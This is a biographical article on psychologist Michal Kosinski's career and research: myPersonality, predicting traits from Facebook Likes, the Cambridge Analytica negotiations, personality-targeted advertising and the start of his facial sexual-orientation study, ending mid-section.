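# Michal Kosinski: career and research from Cambridge psychometrics to Stanford and Hong Kong

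## Education, academic posts and main collaborators

Michal Kosinski is a Polish-American psychologist who studies people through the data they leave online and has recently given psychological tests to AI systems. His best-known paper, from 2013, showed that people's Facebook "likes" reveal a good deal about their personality, politics and private life. He later studied advertising tailored to personality, what a computer can guess from a photograph of a face, and whether large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text) can pass tests that psychologists wrote for children. He is now professor of management and strategy at the University of Hong Kong, according to *Michal Kosinski*, a page by APB Speakers, an agency that books him for talks. Many online biographies predate the move and still place him at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's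 *Michal Kosinski*, a staff page at the university's AI institute, lists him as an assistant professor, a rank he left in 2019.

Kosinski's field is psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits and abilities, usually with tests and questionnaires. A trait such as shyness can't be measured directly, so a psychometrician asks many questions related to it and combines the answers into a score. The psychometrician then checks that the score is reliable, meaning that the same person gets roughly the same result a month later, and valid, meaning that it correlates with what it should, such as how readily the person talks to strangers. A prediction made from Facebook data is also a measurement, so it has to be reliable and valid.

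The trait model in most of this work is the Big Five, the standard model of personality. It describes a person by five scores:

- openness, roughly curiosity and a taste for the new
- conscientiousness, or orderliness and self-discipline
- extraversion, or sociability
- agreeableness, or warmth and readiness to cooperate
- neuroticism, or proneness to worry and low mood

Psychologists used statistics to identify five personality traits. When many people describe their habits and feelings, their answers tend to correlate in about five groups. Each trait is scored on a scale, and most people score near the middle.

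A digital footprint is the record of Likes, posts, photographs, purchases and other activity that a person leaves by using digital services. It is useful to psychometricians because it already exists for millions of people, who don't have to take a test. Because no test is needed, someone can also measure people without their knowledge, which raises privacy concerns.

### Warsaw and Cambridge

Kosinski took a master's degree in psychology at the Warsaw School of Social Sciences and Humanities in 2008 and an MPhil, a shorter research degree, in psychometrics at Cambridge in 2009. These dates come from his Stanford biography, as reproduced in *Michal Kosinski*, a page in Coursalytics' directory of executive courses. According to the same biography, before academia he founded a technology start-up and worked as a brand manager for "a major digital brand", both unnamed in the biography.

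Kosinski received his PhD in psychology, also from Cambridge, in 2014, a year after the Facebook paper that made his name. The aircraft maker Boeing funded the research, and the psychologist David Good and the computer scientist Alan Blackwell supervised it together, according to Crucible Network's *Michal Kosinski*, a page kept by a Cambridge group for interdisciplinary research. Kosinski describes the subject on his website, where he writes that at Cambridge he "pioneered methods of predicting psychological traits from digital footprints". He adds that the university library once displayed the thesis beside Newton's *Principia* and Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which he calls surreal.

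While still a student, he was also deputy director of the university's Psychometrics Centre, which develops and studies tests, from 2010 to 2014. He led the centre's e-Psychometrics Unit as well, according to *Dr Michal Kosinski*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). Some of his work there was fairly ordinary test-making. London Speaker Bureau Asia's *Michal Kosinski* credits him with starting Concerto, an open-source platform for adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far. In 2013 he published a book chapter on software for simulating multistage tests, in which a person's answers to one block of questions determine the difficulty of the next. He was also a visiting lecturer in the mathematics department of the University of Namur, in Belgium, for part of 2012 and 2013.

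The same agency says Kosinski started ApplyMagicSauce, an online engine that predicts traits. He also coordinated research on myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave users personality tests and, with their consent, stored their scores and profile data for research.

Over the same four years he worked with Microsoft Research, though official accounts differ on his role. The Stanford biography lists him as "Researcher, Microsoft Research, 2010-2014", while Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Dr Michal Kosinski* and CSaP both list him as a "research consultant". "Researcher" sounds like a staff job, whereas a consultant is usually an outsider hired for particular work. The Cambridge title seems more likely for someone who was also writing a doctorate and helping to run a university centre, though neither version gives the terms or the hours. London Speaker Bureau places him in the company's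 machine learning group, so his work involved programs that find patterns in data and use them to make predictions.

### Stanford, 2014 to 2026

After his doctorate, Kosinski spent a year as a postdoctoral scholar in Stanford's computer science department (Computer History Museum, *Michal Kosinski*). Stanford's Graduate School of Business hired him as an assistant professor of organizational behavior in 2015, and he became an associate professor in 2019.

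Organizational behavior is the part of management research that studies how people act at work, including what motivates them, how teams decide, who gains power, whom a firm hires and how well that person then does. It draws heavily on psychology and sociology. Kosinski's research statement for the business school, which Coursalytics reproduces, ties his work to the field through individual differences. If personality helps to explain job performance, or how well a person suits a particular job, then a better way of measuring it is useful to anyone who studies organizations. The statement also lists topics less directly related to work, namely consumer preferences, ideology and the recognition of traits from language and facial features. His methods also differ from those of much social psychology, which relies on experiments with modest numbers of volunteers. He describes machine learning,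 data mining and "observational studies involving millions of participants". An observational study records what people do without assigning them to conditions, which makes very large samples practical but causes harder to establish.

In April 2025 the business school's faculty voted against giving Kosinski tenure. The vote became public because Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organizational behavior known for research on power, criticized it in an essay on LinkedIn. Pfeffer had been at the school for nearly 46 years. *A Star Professor Dings Stanford For Denying A Colleague Tenure* (Byrne, 2025) reported what the essay said.

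Pfeffer called Kosinski "a once in a generation scholar". He counted 18 papers in the most prestigious social psychology journals, seven in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and more than 24,000 citations on Google Scholar, which he said was more than most full professors at the school had, including some with careers three times as long. He attributed the vote to people's tendency to favour those who resemble them, writing that Kosinski was "different, not a traditional social psychologist", with other methods and a different focus on theory. He thought the school had acted against its own professed belief in innovation and theoretical diversity.

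The figures are strong evidence of productivity and reach but weaker evidence about the tenure decision, since a committee also weighs things that citation counts do not capture, such as how far the work advances theory in the hiring field. Pfeffer's account of why colleagues voted as they did is one colleague's interpretation, and Byrne's article includes no reply from Stanford.

Stanford Report's *Report of the president* (2025), a list of faculty appointments that the president had approved, includes Kosinski's reappointment as associate professor "for the period July 7, 2025, through July 6, 2026". The entry is under "other reappointments", separate from the appointments and promotions "without limit of time", and the list gives no reasons for any entry. American universities commonly allow a final year after refusing tenure, and the dates are consistent with that, but the list does not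 describe the year that way.

### The move to Hong Kong

Pfeffer had predicted that Kosinski would soon find another post. London Speaker Bureau reports that he joined the University of Hong Kong as a full professor "after twelve years at Stanford", but gives no starting date. He most likely moved in or around the summer of 2026, since he began his postdoctoral post at Stanford in 2014 and his last appointment there ran out in 2026.

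The evidence for the new title is weaker than for anything earlier in his career, because it comes from three agencies that sell his talks. *Michal Kosinski Profile*, on the site of the agency Speaking.com, shares most of its wording with APB Speakers' text, and both probably come from one original. Still, an agency has little to gain from inventing an employer that any client could check, and the title matches the university's structure. HKU Business School's *Dawei WANG* shows that Management and Strategy is an area of the school. Wang, an assistant professor in that area, runs experiments on AI systems, which is close to what Kosinski now does. The London agency describes Kosinski's current research as the study of reasoning, agency and visual cognition in the most advanced AI models, using methods that psychologists developed for people.

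### Main collaborators

Kosinski has worked with a fairly small group of collaborators, most of it formed at Cambridge. His main collaborator is David Stillwell, a psychologist at the Psychometrics Centre who created myPersonality with him and co-wrote nearly all the major Facebook papers. John Rust, an older psychometrician, directed the centre while Kosinski was his deputy. Thore Graepel, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research, was the third author of the 2013 paper on Likes, with Kosinski and Stillwell.

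Two younger researchers led the studies that followed. Wu Youyou, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, was first author of a 2015 paper comparing a computer's judgments of personality with those of friends and relatives. Sandra Matz led the 2017 experiments on psychological targeting, which fits a message to the personality of its audience. Matz has since become a professor at Columbia University and written a book, *Mindmasters*, according to Columbia Business School's *Sandra Matz*.

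During his Stanford years, Kosinski also worked with people outside this group. Yilun Wang was first author of the disputed study of faces and sexual orientation, which appeared in print in 2018. Thilo Hagendorff, a German researcher on AI and ethics, led a 2023 study of reasoning errors in language models, with Sarah Fabi as the other co-author. Several of the papers publicly known as Kosinski's have someone else as first author, a position that in psychology normally goes to the person who did the most work.

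### Textbook, awards and claims of influence

*Modern Psychometrics* is a standard introduction to how psychological tests are built and evaluated. Rust wrote the earlier editions with the psychologist Susan Golombok. Kosinski and Stillwell joined him as authors for the 2020 edition, which expanded its coverage of online testing and digital footprints. Kosinski has also written about the use of big data in the sixth edition of the *Handbook of Social Psychology*.

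His early honours largely reflected the attention his work received. In 2013 the trade publication DataIQ and IBM named him one of the 50 most influential people in big data. Altmetrics, which tracks mentions of research in the news and on social media, ranked two of his papers 9th and 21st in its top 100 for 2013, and another 22nd for 2015. Such rankings measure how much people discussed a paper, whether or not they liked it. The Association for Psychological Science gave him its Rising Star award in 2015.

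Recognition from personality psychologists came later and in a cluster. Kosinski lists these:

| Year | Award | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Early Achievement Award | European Association of Personality Psychology |
| 2024 | Diener Award in Personality Psychology | Society for Personality and Social Psychology |
| 2024 | Distinguished Fellow | Society for Personality and Social Psychology |
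| 2024 | William Stern's Honorary Award | Wroclaw University |
| 2025 | Early Career Award | Association for Research in Personality |

The Diener Award, given in mid-career, is the most senior of the prizes. According to Kosinski's own website, it is widely regarded as the most distinguished mid-career award in psychology. The site also lists more than 80 peer-reviewed papers and an h-index of 63, meaning that 63 of his papers have each been cited at least 63 times.

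Kosinski is also the source of some of the larger claims about his influence. He writes that his research fed directly into privacy rules and led to the record $5 billion penalty against Facebook, and that he was behind the first press article to warn against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data. Byrne repeats the sentence about the fine almost word for word without citing a source. Speaking.com goes further, crediting his work with driving the whole case at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency that imposed the penalty. It is easy to believe that his findings fed a public argument about privacy, but the claim that they led to a particular fine is much stronger, and establishing it would require the regulator's own account of the case.

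## myPersonality and predicting traits from Facebook Likes

Kosinski's Facebook research depended on myPersonality, an app that David Stillwell built in the summer of 2007, between a psychology degree and a doctorate at the University of Nottingham. According to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), Stillwell planned to share a personality questionnaire with his 50 Facebook friends, though Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that there were 150. The friends passed it on to their own friends, and soon thousands of people were taking it every day. Kosinski met Stillwell in 2009 and joined the project. They closed the app in 2012 because they didn't have time to maintain it. By then, six million people had taken at least one test.

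### How the app worked

Users opened the app inside Facebook, filled in a questionnaire and saw their scores at once. The app eventually offered 25 psychological tests. Feedback was the only reward, and the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre argues that this made people answer honestly and carefully. That is reasonable, since people who lie on such a test learn little from their scores. But it doesn't correct for who chose to take part. In the sample Kosinski used for his 2013 paper, the average age was under 26 and 62% were women.

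Users who took a test could also choose to donate their Facebook profile data. To do this, they had to agree to a consent statement and then confirm the choice in a pop-up window from Facebook. About 40% did so. Depending on the user, the donated data included age, location, status updates and the list of pages the person had Liked. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never recorded anything about users' friends.

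The two men, both graduate students, then removed the names and let other academics apply for the data. Applicants registered as collaborators and agreed to protect the data and not to make money directly from it. By 2018 more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had registered, including researchers at Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to Sophos News' *Facebook app left 3 million users' data exposed for four years* (2018), which summarizes a *New Scientist* investigation. Stillwell and Kosinski count more than 100 papers by these collaborators. The data was an extraordinary resource for psychology, where a study might have had a few hundred undergraduates.

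### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The best-known paper to use the data is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013. The researchers built a table with one row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had Liked the page and 0 if not. About 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells, or roughly 0.3%, held a 1.

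A table that wide and empty is awkward to work with, because most pages have Likes from very few people. The researchers shrank it with singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. It replaces thousands of columns with a small number of components, each a weighted sum of Likes, and picks the weights to preserve as much of the original table as possible. Pages that the same people tend to Like end up with similar weights.

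An invented example with four people and four Likes shows the steps. Ana, Ben and Cara have taken a test of openness, and Dev has not.

| Invented user | Poetry | Museum | Football | Trucks | Component 1 | Component 2 | Openness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 40 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | unknown |

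Decomposing the first three rows gives two components. Component 1 adds half a point for every Like, so it mostly measures how many pages a person has Liked. Component 2 adds half a point each for poetry and the museum and subtracts half a point each for football and trucks. This divide between culture and sport arises because the people who Like poetry also Like the museum, not because anyone specified it.

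The next step is regression, which finds the weights that best turn the components into the known test scores. Here the answer is:

openness = 50 + 5 × (component 1) + 15 × (component 2)

For Ana, that gives 50 + 5 + 15 = 70, which is right. For Dev, who never took the test and Liked only one page, it predicts 50 + 2.5 + 7.5 = 60.

The perfect fit for Ana, Ben and Cara doesn't show that the formula predicts well, since three adjustable numbers can match these three scores whatever they are. The formula has to be tested on people whose data was not used to fit it. Kosinski and colleagues split their volunteers into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They used 100 components for most traits and 30 for traits where they had data on fewer people. They used linear regression for numbers such as age, and logistic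 regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability, for traits with two possible values, such as party.

### What the 2013 results mean

The paper measures accuracy in two ways. For traits with a numerical score, it gives the correlation, r, between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 0 means the prediction is useless, and 1 means predicted and actual scores lie on a straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, so a prediction with an r of 0.4 accounts for 16%.

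The AUC measures how well a model predicts a trait with two categories. It is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| What the model predicted | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 | Very strong |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 | Very strong |
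| Gay or straight, men | AUC 0.88 | Strong |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 | Strong |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 | Strong |
| Gay or straight, women | AUC 0.75 | Moderate |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | AUC 0.65 to 0.73 | Modest |
| Whether parents stayed together until the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 | Weak |
| Age | r = 0.75 | Strong |
| Openness | r = 0.43 | Moderate |
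| Extraversion | r = 0.40 | Moderate |
| Intelligence | r = 0.39 | Moderate |
| The other three Big Five traits; satisfaction with life | r = 0.17 to 0.30 | Weak |

Kosinski and colleagues wrote that the model tells gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", where each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, based on the "Interested in" field on their profiles. If the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, an AUC of 0.88 would allow a cut-off that catches about 65% of gay men and wrongly flags 10% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, 43 of them gay, it would flag 28 gay men and 96 straight men, so more than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The researchers warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life.

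The privacy argument holds even without near-perfect accuracy. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked anything explicitly gay. The model used popular pages that each carried a little information, such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, so a gay man who avoided the obvious pages would still have revealed something about his orientation. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, although the two have no apparent connection, and nobody could have known in advance to hide it.

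The results for personality were more modest than the paper's reputation suggests. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the correlation for openness, 0.43, was close to the 0.50 between two sittings of the same questionnaire, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test. The closeness partly reflects a weak test, since the questionnaire had only 20 questions for all five traits and 0.50 is a low correlation between two sittings. For the other traits, the correlations from Likes were about half those between sittings.

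### What Microsoft's researchers added

Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research designed the 2013 study and analysed the data with Kosinski, and the company paid for part of Kosinski's work. Psychologists already knew how to write the questionnaires, but the techniques for compressing huge, sparse tables came from machine learning, where engineers used them to recommend films and products.

In an earlier joint study, *Personality and Patterns of Facebook Usage* (2012), Yoram Bachrach of Microsoft Research worked with Kosinski, Graepel, Stillwell and Pushmeet Kohli on the profiles of 180,000 myPersonality users. They measured users' activity by counting their friends, groups, events and photographs, then combined the counts to predict each trait. Extraversion was among the easiest traits to predict and agreeableness was the hardest. Friend counts reveal little about taste, and the move to Likes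 a year later gave the models far more detail.

### Computers against friends and spouses

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published a study in PNAS comparing personality judgments made by computers from Facebook Likes with those made by people. According to the University of Cambridge, 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Likes. Some had also invited friends or relatives to describe them on a 10-item form; 17,622 volunteers were described by one person and another 14,410 by two. The researchers then compared how well the human and computer judgments matched the volunteers' own answers.

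On average the computer's judgments correlated at 0.56 with the self-ratings and those of the human judges at 0.49. Accuracy rose with the number of Likes:

| Human judge | Likes the computer needed to do better |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes at the time, so the computer would typically be more accurate than a brother or mother but less accurate than a husband or wife. The human judges' accuracy was close to the average from decades of earlier research on how well people know each other.

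"More accurate" here means closer to what people say about themselves, a measure that favours the computer. The researchers trained the model, but not the friends, to reproduce questionnaire scores. A Like is also partly a public statement of who someone wants to be, and the same wish may influence questionnaire answers. If a man rates himself as warm and Likes pages about kindness, but his wife finds him cold, the study counts the computer as right and the wife as wrong, even though she may know something about him that he doesn't.

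Youyou and colleagues recognized this problem and also tested the judgments against measures such as substance use, political attitudes and health. The computer again did better than the human judges, which is better evidence than agreement with self-ratings. But this falls well short of showing that a computer knows a person better than the family does, because the computer estimated only five personality scores, and families know a great deal that those scores don't capture.

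### What text and Likes can predict now

These figures describe Americans on Facebook before the app closed in 2012, but later work found similar accuracy in predicting personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that Azucar and colleagues pooled studies of social media data and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The 2015 study's figure of 0.56 is well above that range. That study used a longer questionnaire, which gave the model more reliable scores to predict and may explain part of the gap.

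Large language models have changed the method of predicting traits more than its accuracy. Sandra Matz, who had worked with Kosinski on advertising, and Heinrich Peters gave Facebook posts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training the models for the task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the models' estimates correlated with self-ratings at 0.29 to 0.33. It also cites a study by Piastra and Catellani, who found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 for ChatGPT-4. They also found that the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

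Results look stronger with better text. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), the psychologist Aidan Wright and colleagues had widely available AI models rate people from short passages in their own words. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the models predicted personality, daily emotions and key behaviours at least as accurately as those closest to the person. In a related study of mental health symptoms, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, model ratings based on a few minutes of recorded diary correlated at 0.42 with self-reports, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who knew the person or, in some cases, by clinicians.

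A computer still agrees with people's self-descriptions about as well as a friend does. In 2013 a researcher needed tens of thousands of volunteers who had both taken a test and shared their Likes to make such predictions, but today anyone with a chatbot and a page of someone's writing can try. The 2013 paper warned that people could lose control of what others infer about them, and that warning is more pressing now than when Kosinski and his colleagues wrote it.

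### What happened to the data

In March 2018, Facebook began reviewing apps that had collected user data, after news reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data from another Cambridge academic's app. Facebook suspended myPersonality on 7 April. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data that month, saying that vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

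In May, *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password for the data had been on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, for about four years, and that anyone could find them with a web search. The Hill's *3 million Facebook users affected by new data leak* reported that the scores of 3.1 million people were accessible. Stillwell and Kosinski said that a professor at an American university had breached the terms by putting the login in a file for students, and that they closed the account when they learned of it. They said it was the only such incident in nine years.

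The password got out through a professor's carelessness, and the data it protected was sensitive. Each record had a number in place of a name, but it also included the person's age, gender, location, status updates and test results. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, told *New Scientist* that "You could re-identify someone online from a status update, gender and date." She was surely right about the status updates, since the text of a public post can lead back to its author. Removing names from data like this offers little protection, and Kosinski's own research had shown how much such data reveals.

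Cambridge said that the app predated both men's arrival, that it "did not go through our ethical approval processes" and that the university neither owned nor controlled the data. This fits poorly with the Psychometrics Centre's own page about the project, which describes users "sharing it with us".

Facebook banned myPersonality on 22 August 2018, having previously banned only the app behind the Cambridge Analytica affair. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, wrote that the app's makers had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said that it would tell roughly four million people their data might have been misused, and that it had no evidence the app had taken data about their friends.

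Stillwell answered that users had given every necessary consent, and that banning an app that had been out of use since July 2012 was "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons". He declined to say whether he had refused the audit when Fleishman (2018) asked him for *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout*. He had a stronger point about Facebook's surprise. The company almost certainly knew about the project, since it had invited him to a workshop on academic use of its data in 2011 and had Kosinski present myPersonality results at a symposium in 2015. But that does not mean Facebook knew how well the researchers guarded the files, which Stillwell's statement to Fleishman did not address.

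The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, audited the Psychometrics Centre and made 42 recommendations. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (ICO, 2018) described several problems, including difficulty working out who had had access to personal data in the centre's projects. The regulator did not consider enforcement action against the university because, in its view, Cambridge was not legally responsible for the data at issue. Its inquiry into myPersonality was still open then, and the main question was whether someone could undo the anonymization. The report to Parliament on the end of the wider investigation (ICO, 2020) listed fines against Facebook and several other organizations and a prosecution of Cambridge Analytica's parent group, but no penalty against Stillwell or Kosinski.

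## Cambridge Analytica, targeted advertising and facial recognition

SCL, a British group that ran election campaigns, did most of its business under the brand name Cambridge Analytica. In early 2014, SCL wanted personality scores for American voters, and a Cambridge doctoral student who worked for it part-time introduced its representative, Chris Wylie, to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university. Kogan had his own laboratory and Facebook app. He wasn't a member of the Psychometrics Centre, but WIRED reported in June 2018 that he had attended its meetings and examined Kosinski's doctoral thesis.

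### The offer to the Psychometrics Centre

According to Kogan's 2018 statement to a House of Commons committee, *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, he sent Wylie to David Stillwell, and SCL tried to acquire the myPersonality database. Stillwell thought about it for a few months and refused, because he had told users that the data was for academic work. According to Kogan, he, Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed an alternative in which Kogan would collect new Facebook data with his app, the Centre would run it through its existing models for predicting personality from Likes, and SCL would get the scores.

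According to Kogan's evidence in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the plan failed over the price. Wylie had mentioned a budget of about $2 million, and Kogan set aside $500,000 of it for the Centre. SCL then decided to pay only for data collection, which cost about $800,000, nearly all of it paid to survey participants. Kogan suggested $100,000 for the Centre instead. The Centre refused, and SCL told Kogan to drop the Centre from the project. Kogan and a colleague, Joseph Chancellor, built the models themselves through a new company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014.

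Kosinski gave a different account to the Swiss publication *Das Magazin*, whose investigation appeared in English as *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016). He said Kogan approached him on behalf of a client Kogan wouldn't name. Kosinski and his colleagues considered the offer, which would have brought the Centre a great deal of money. When Kogan finally named SCL, Kosinski looked it up and found that it specialized in influencing elections. "The whole thing started to stink," he said. He also discovered that Kogan had registered a company to do business with SCL, and suspected that the company had copied his method. He broke off contact and told the Centre's director, John Rust.

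Both men agree that Rust then learned of the affair. Rust complained to the university, and SCL wrote to it in Kogan's defence. According to Kogan, Rust complained that Kogan had promised the Centre $500,000 and was now trying to swindle it. An MP on the committee quoted an email in which Rust called Kogan's plan a "get rich quick" scheme at the Centre's expense. Kogan put this down to paranoia and said that Kosinski and Stillwell had avoided his fate because of greed.

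Kogan had good reason to spread the blame, but Rust's email came from the Centre's own side and suggests that money mattered a good deal. WIRED also found that the talks soured when the Centre's share of the budget shrank. Kosinski's claim that he learned of the client late is harder to believe, at least for the Centre as a whole, since Stillwell met the firm in February 2014, according to a letter from SCL quoted at the hearing. Stillwell may not have told him. Kosinski could also have both resented the fee and been truly alarmed about the client.

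In 2010, Kosinski and Stillwell founded Cambridge Personality Research, which sold a tool for targeting adverts by personality, according to The Nation's *Cambridge Analytica Showed Us the Dangers of 'Academic Commercialism'*. In 2011 the university promoted another of their tools, LikeAudience, and pointed out its value to politicians in an election. The company failed, and they filed to dissolve it in July 2015. They hadn't declared the company in their research papers, and told the magazine they didn't consider it a conflict of interest.

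The Nation also describes a 2013 version of an app called YouAreWhatYouLike, a joint project between the Centre and the marketing firm CubeYou. Its terms gave both partners access to the Likes, religion and politics of users' friends, who had not consented. The Centre had put its name to these terms, although they broke its own rule about consent. Kosinski called the partnership a proof of concept that made no money. The Centre's executive director, Vesselin Popov, said that CubeYou had made the app, and that the Centre used the Likes of users and their friends only to show predictions and never stored or analysed the other kinds of data.

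### From complaint to scandal

In December 2014, Rust warned the university's legal department that Kogan was collecting data on people who had never used his app. If 100,000 people signed up and each had 150 friends, he wrote, Kogan would reach 15 million people. A *Guardian* reporter was already asking Kogan, Stillwell and Kosinski questions. In December 2015, *The Guardian* published the first major report on the affair, which revealed that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological profiles built on Facebook data.

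The newspaper cited documents showing that Kogan had introduced SCL to the idea of modelling personality from social media. Kosinski claims to have been "behind" this first report, which could mean that he passed documents to the newspaper, but his website doesn't describe what he did and the article didn't name its source. The story drew limited attention until March 2018, when Wylie went public and it became a worldwide scandal.

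The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre maintains that it never worked with SCL or Kogan's company in any way. Its *Statement on politics* adds that the university obtained formal assurances from Kogan that he had not given SCL any data or models developed by Stillwell, Kosinski or others at the university. This is probably true of the finished project, but the statement leaves out the negotiations.

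The official findings are consistent with the Centre's denial. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO traced SCL's personality scores to Kogan's own app. About 300,000 people had used the app, which gathered data on up to 87 million people, including users' friends. SCL ended up with data on roughly 30 million American voters. The ICO did not mention any use of myPersonality or the Centre's models in the letter. It described SCL's methods as mostly standard and said they used free, publicly available software. Kogan did not need the Centre's code, because Kosinski and his colleagues had published the method in 2013. Kogan told MPs he had learned enough machine learning to do the work in a week.

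It's doubtful that the scores were much use. Kogan estimated they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%, and that assuming everyone was average would have been more accurate. He had an interest in saying so, but the ICO also found that some of SCL's own staff were sceptical, and it thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data was used to build them. The investigators found a serious breach of privacy, but no evidence that it had changed an election. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used the data from Kogan's company.

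### Matching adverts to personality

Kosinski also helped to test whether adverts tailored to personality work at all. Sandra Matz, Kosinski, the marketing researcher Gideon Nave and Stillwell published three experiments in PNAS in November 2017, under the title *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*.

Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, but not by personality. The researchers used myPersonality to work out the average personality of the people who Liked each page, then picked pages with especially high or low averages. Fans of *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted, so an advert aimed at them would reach a fairly introverted audience without the researchers knowing anyone's individual score.

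They then wrote adverts to suit each audience. For a beauty retailer, the extraverted version showed women dancing among other people, and the introverted version was quieter, with a line about beauty not needing to shout. Each audience saw both kinds, so the researchers could compare matched with mismatched adverts. For a crossword app, one version appealed to creativity, for people high in openness, and the other to tradition, for people low in openness. In the third experiment, the audience for a puzzle game leaned introverted, so the researchers compared a message about winding down after a hard day with the company's usual advert, which had a more excited tone.

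| Product | People reached | Clicks | Sales or installs | Gain from the matched advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 10,346 | 390 sales | 54% more sales |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1,130 | 500 installs | 38% more clicks, 31% more installs |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 3,173 | 1,837 installs | 30% more clicks, 20% more installs |

The percentages sound large because the starting rates were tiny. Only about 12 in every 100,000 people who saw a beauty advert bought anything. If equal numbers saw matched and mismatched versions, a gain of 54% means roughly 15 sales per 100,000 instead of 10. For the crossword app, matched adverts drew about four extra clicks per 1,000 people. Gains of that size would be valuable to a company that pays for millions of adverts, but almost everyone in the experiments ignored both the matched and mismatched versions.

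Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments, raised the more serious objection in a 2018 letter to PNAS. They argued that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to adverts. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advert, favouring people it predicts will respond. The dancing advert may have gone to different extraverts from the quiet one, perhaps younger people or keener shoppers. In that case, some of the difference in sales could have come from who saw the adverts.

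Matz and her colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. If it had found better customers for one advert, that advert should have done better with both audiences. Each advert instead did better with the audience it was written for, and the result held after they accounted for age. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, but delivery software can also find the most responsive introverts for an introverted advert, which would produce the same pattern. In 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues showed how strong such sorting can be by running job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting. The adverts for lumber work went to an audience that was about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers went to one that was about 85% female.

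The matched campaigns did better, but it's less certain how much of the gain came from personality. The experiments also advertised cosmetics and games, and a vote is probably harder to influence than a decision to install a free puzzle game. The results do support one of Kogan's points to the MPs, that a campaign could target Facebook adverts by personality using Facebook's ordinary advertising tools and didn't need a secret database.

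### Sexual orientation and faces

Kosinski moved to Stanford after his doctorate and wrote his most disputed paper there with Yilun Wang. They released *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* in September 2017, and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published it in 2018.

The photographs came from public profiles on an American dating site. Wang and Kosinski classed people as gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for. They kept only white users aged 18 to 40 whose faces were clearly visible, with equal numbers of gay and straight people. That left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people.

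To detect sexual orientation, Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing neural network that other researchers had built to recognize the same person in different photographs. It turns each face into 4,096 numbers, most of which have no simple meaning such as "nose length". Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and used logistic regression, the technique from the Likes study, to find the weights that best separated the faces of gay and straight people. They tested the resulting model on people whose pictures had not been used to fit it.

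| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Computer, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| People, one photograph | 61% | 54% |

Like the AUCs for Likes, these figures measure how often the model chose correctly between two people. Given a single photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 81% of the time. Identifying gay men in a larger group is again much harder.

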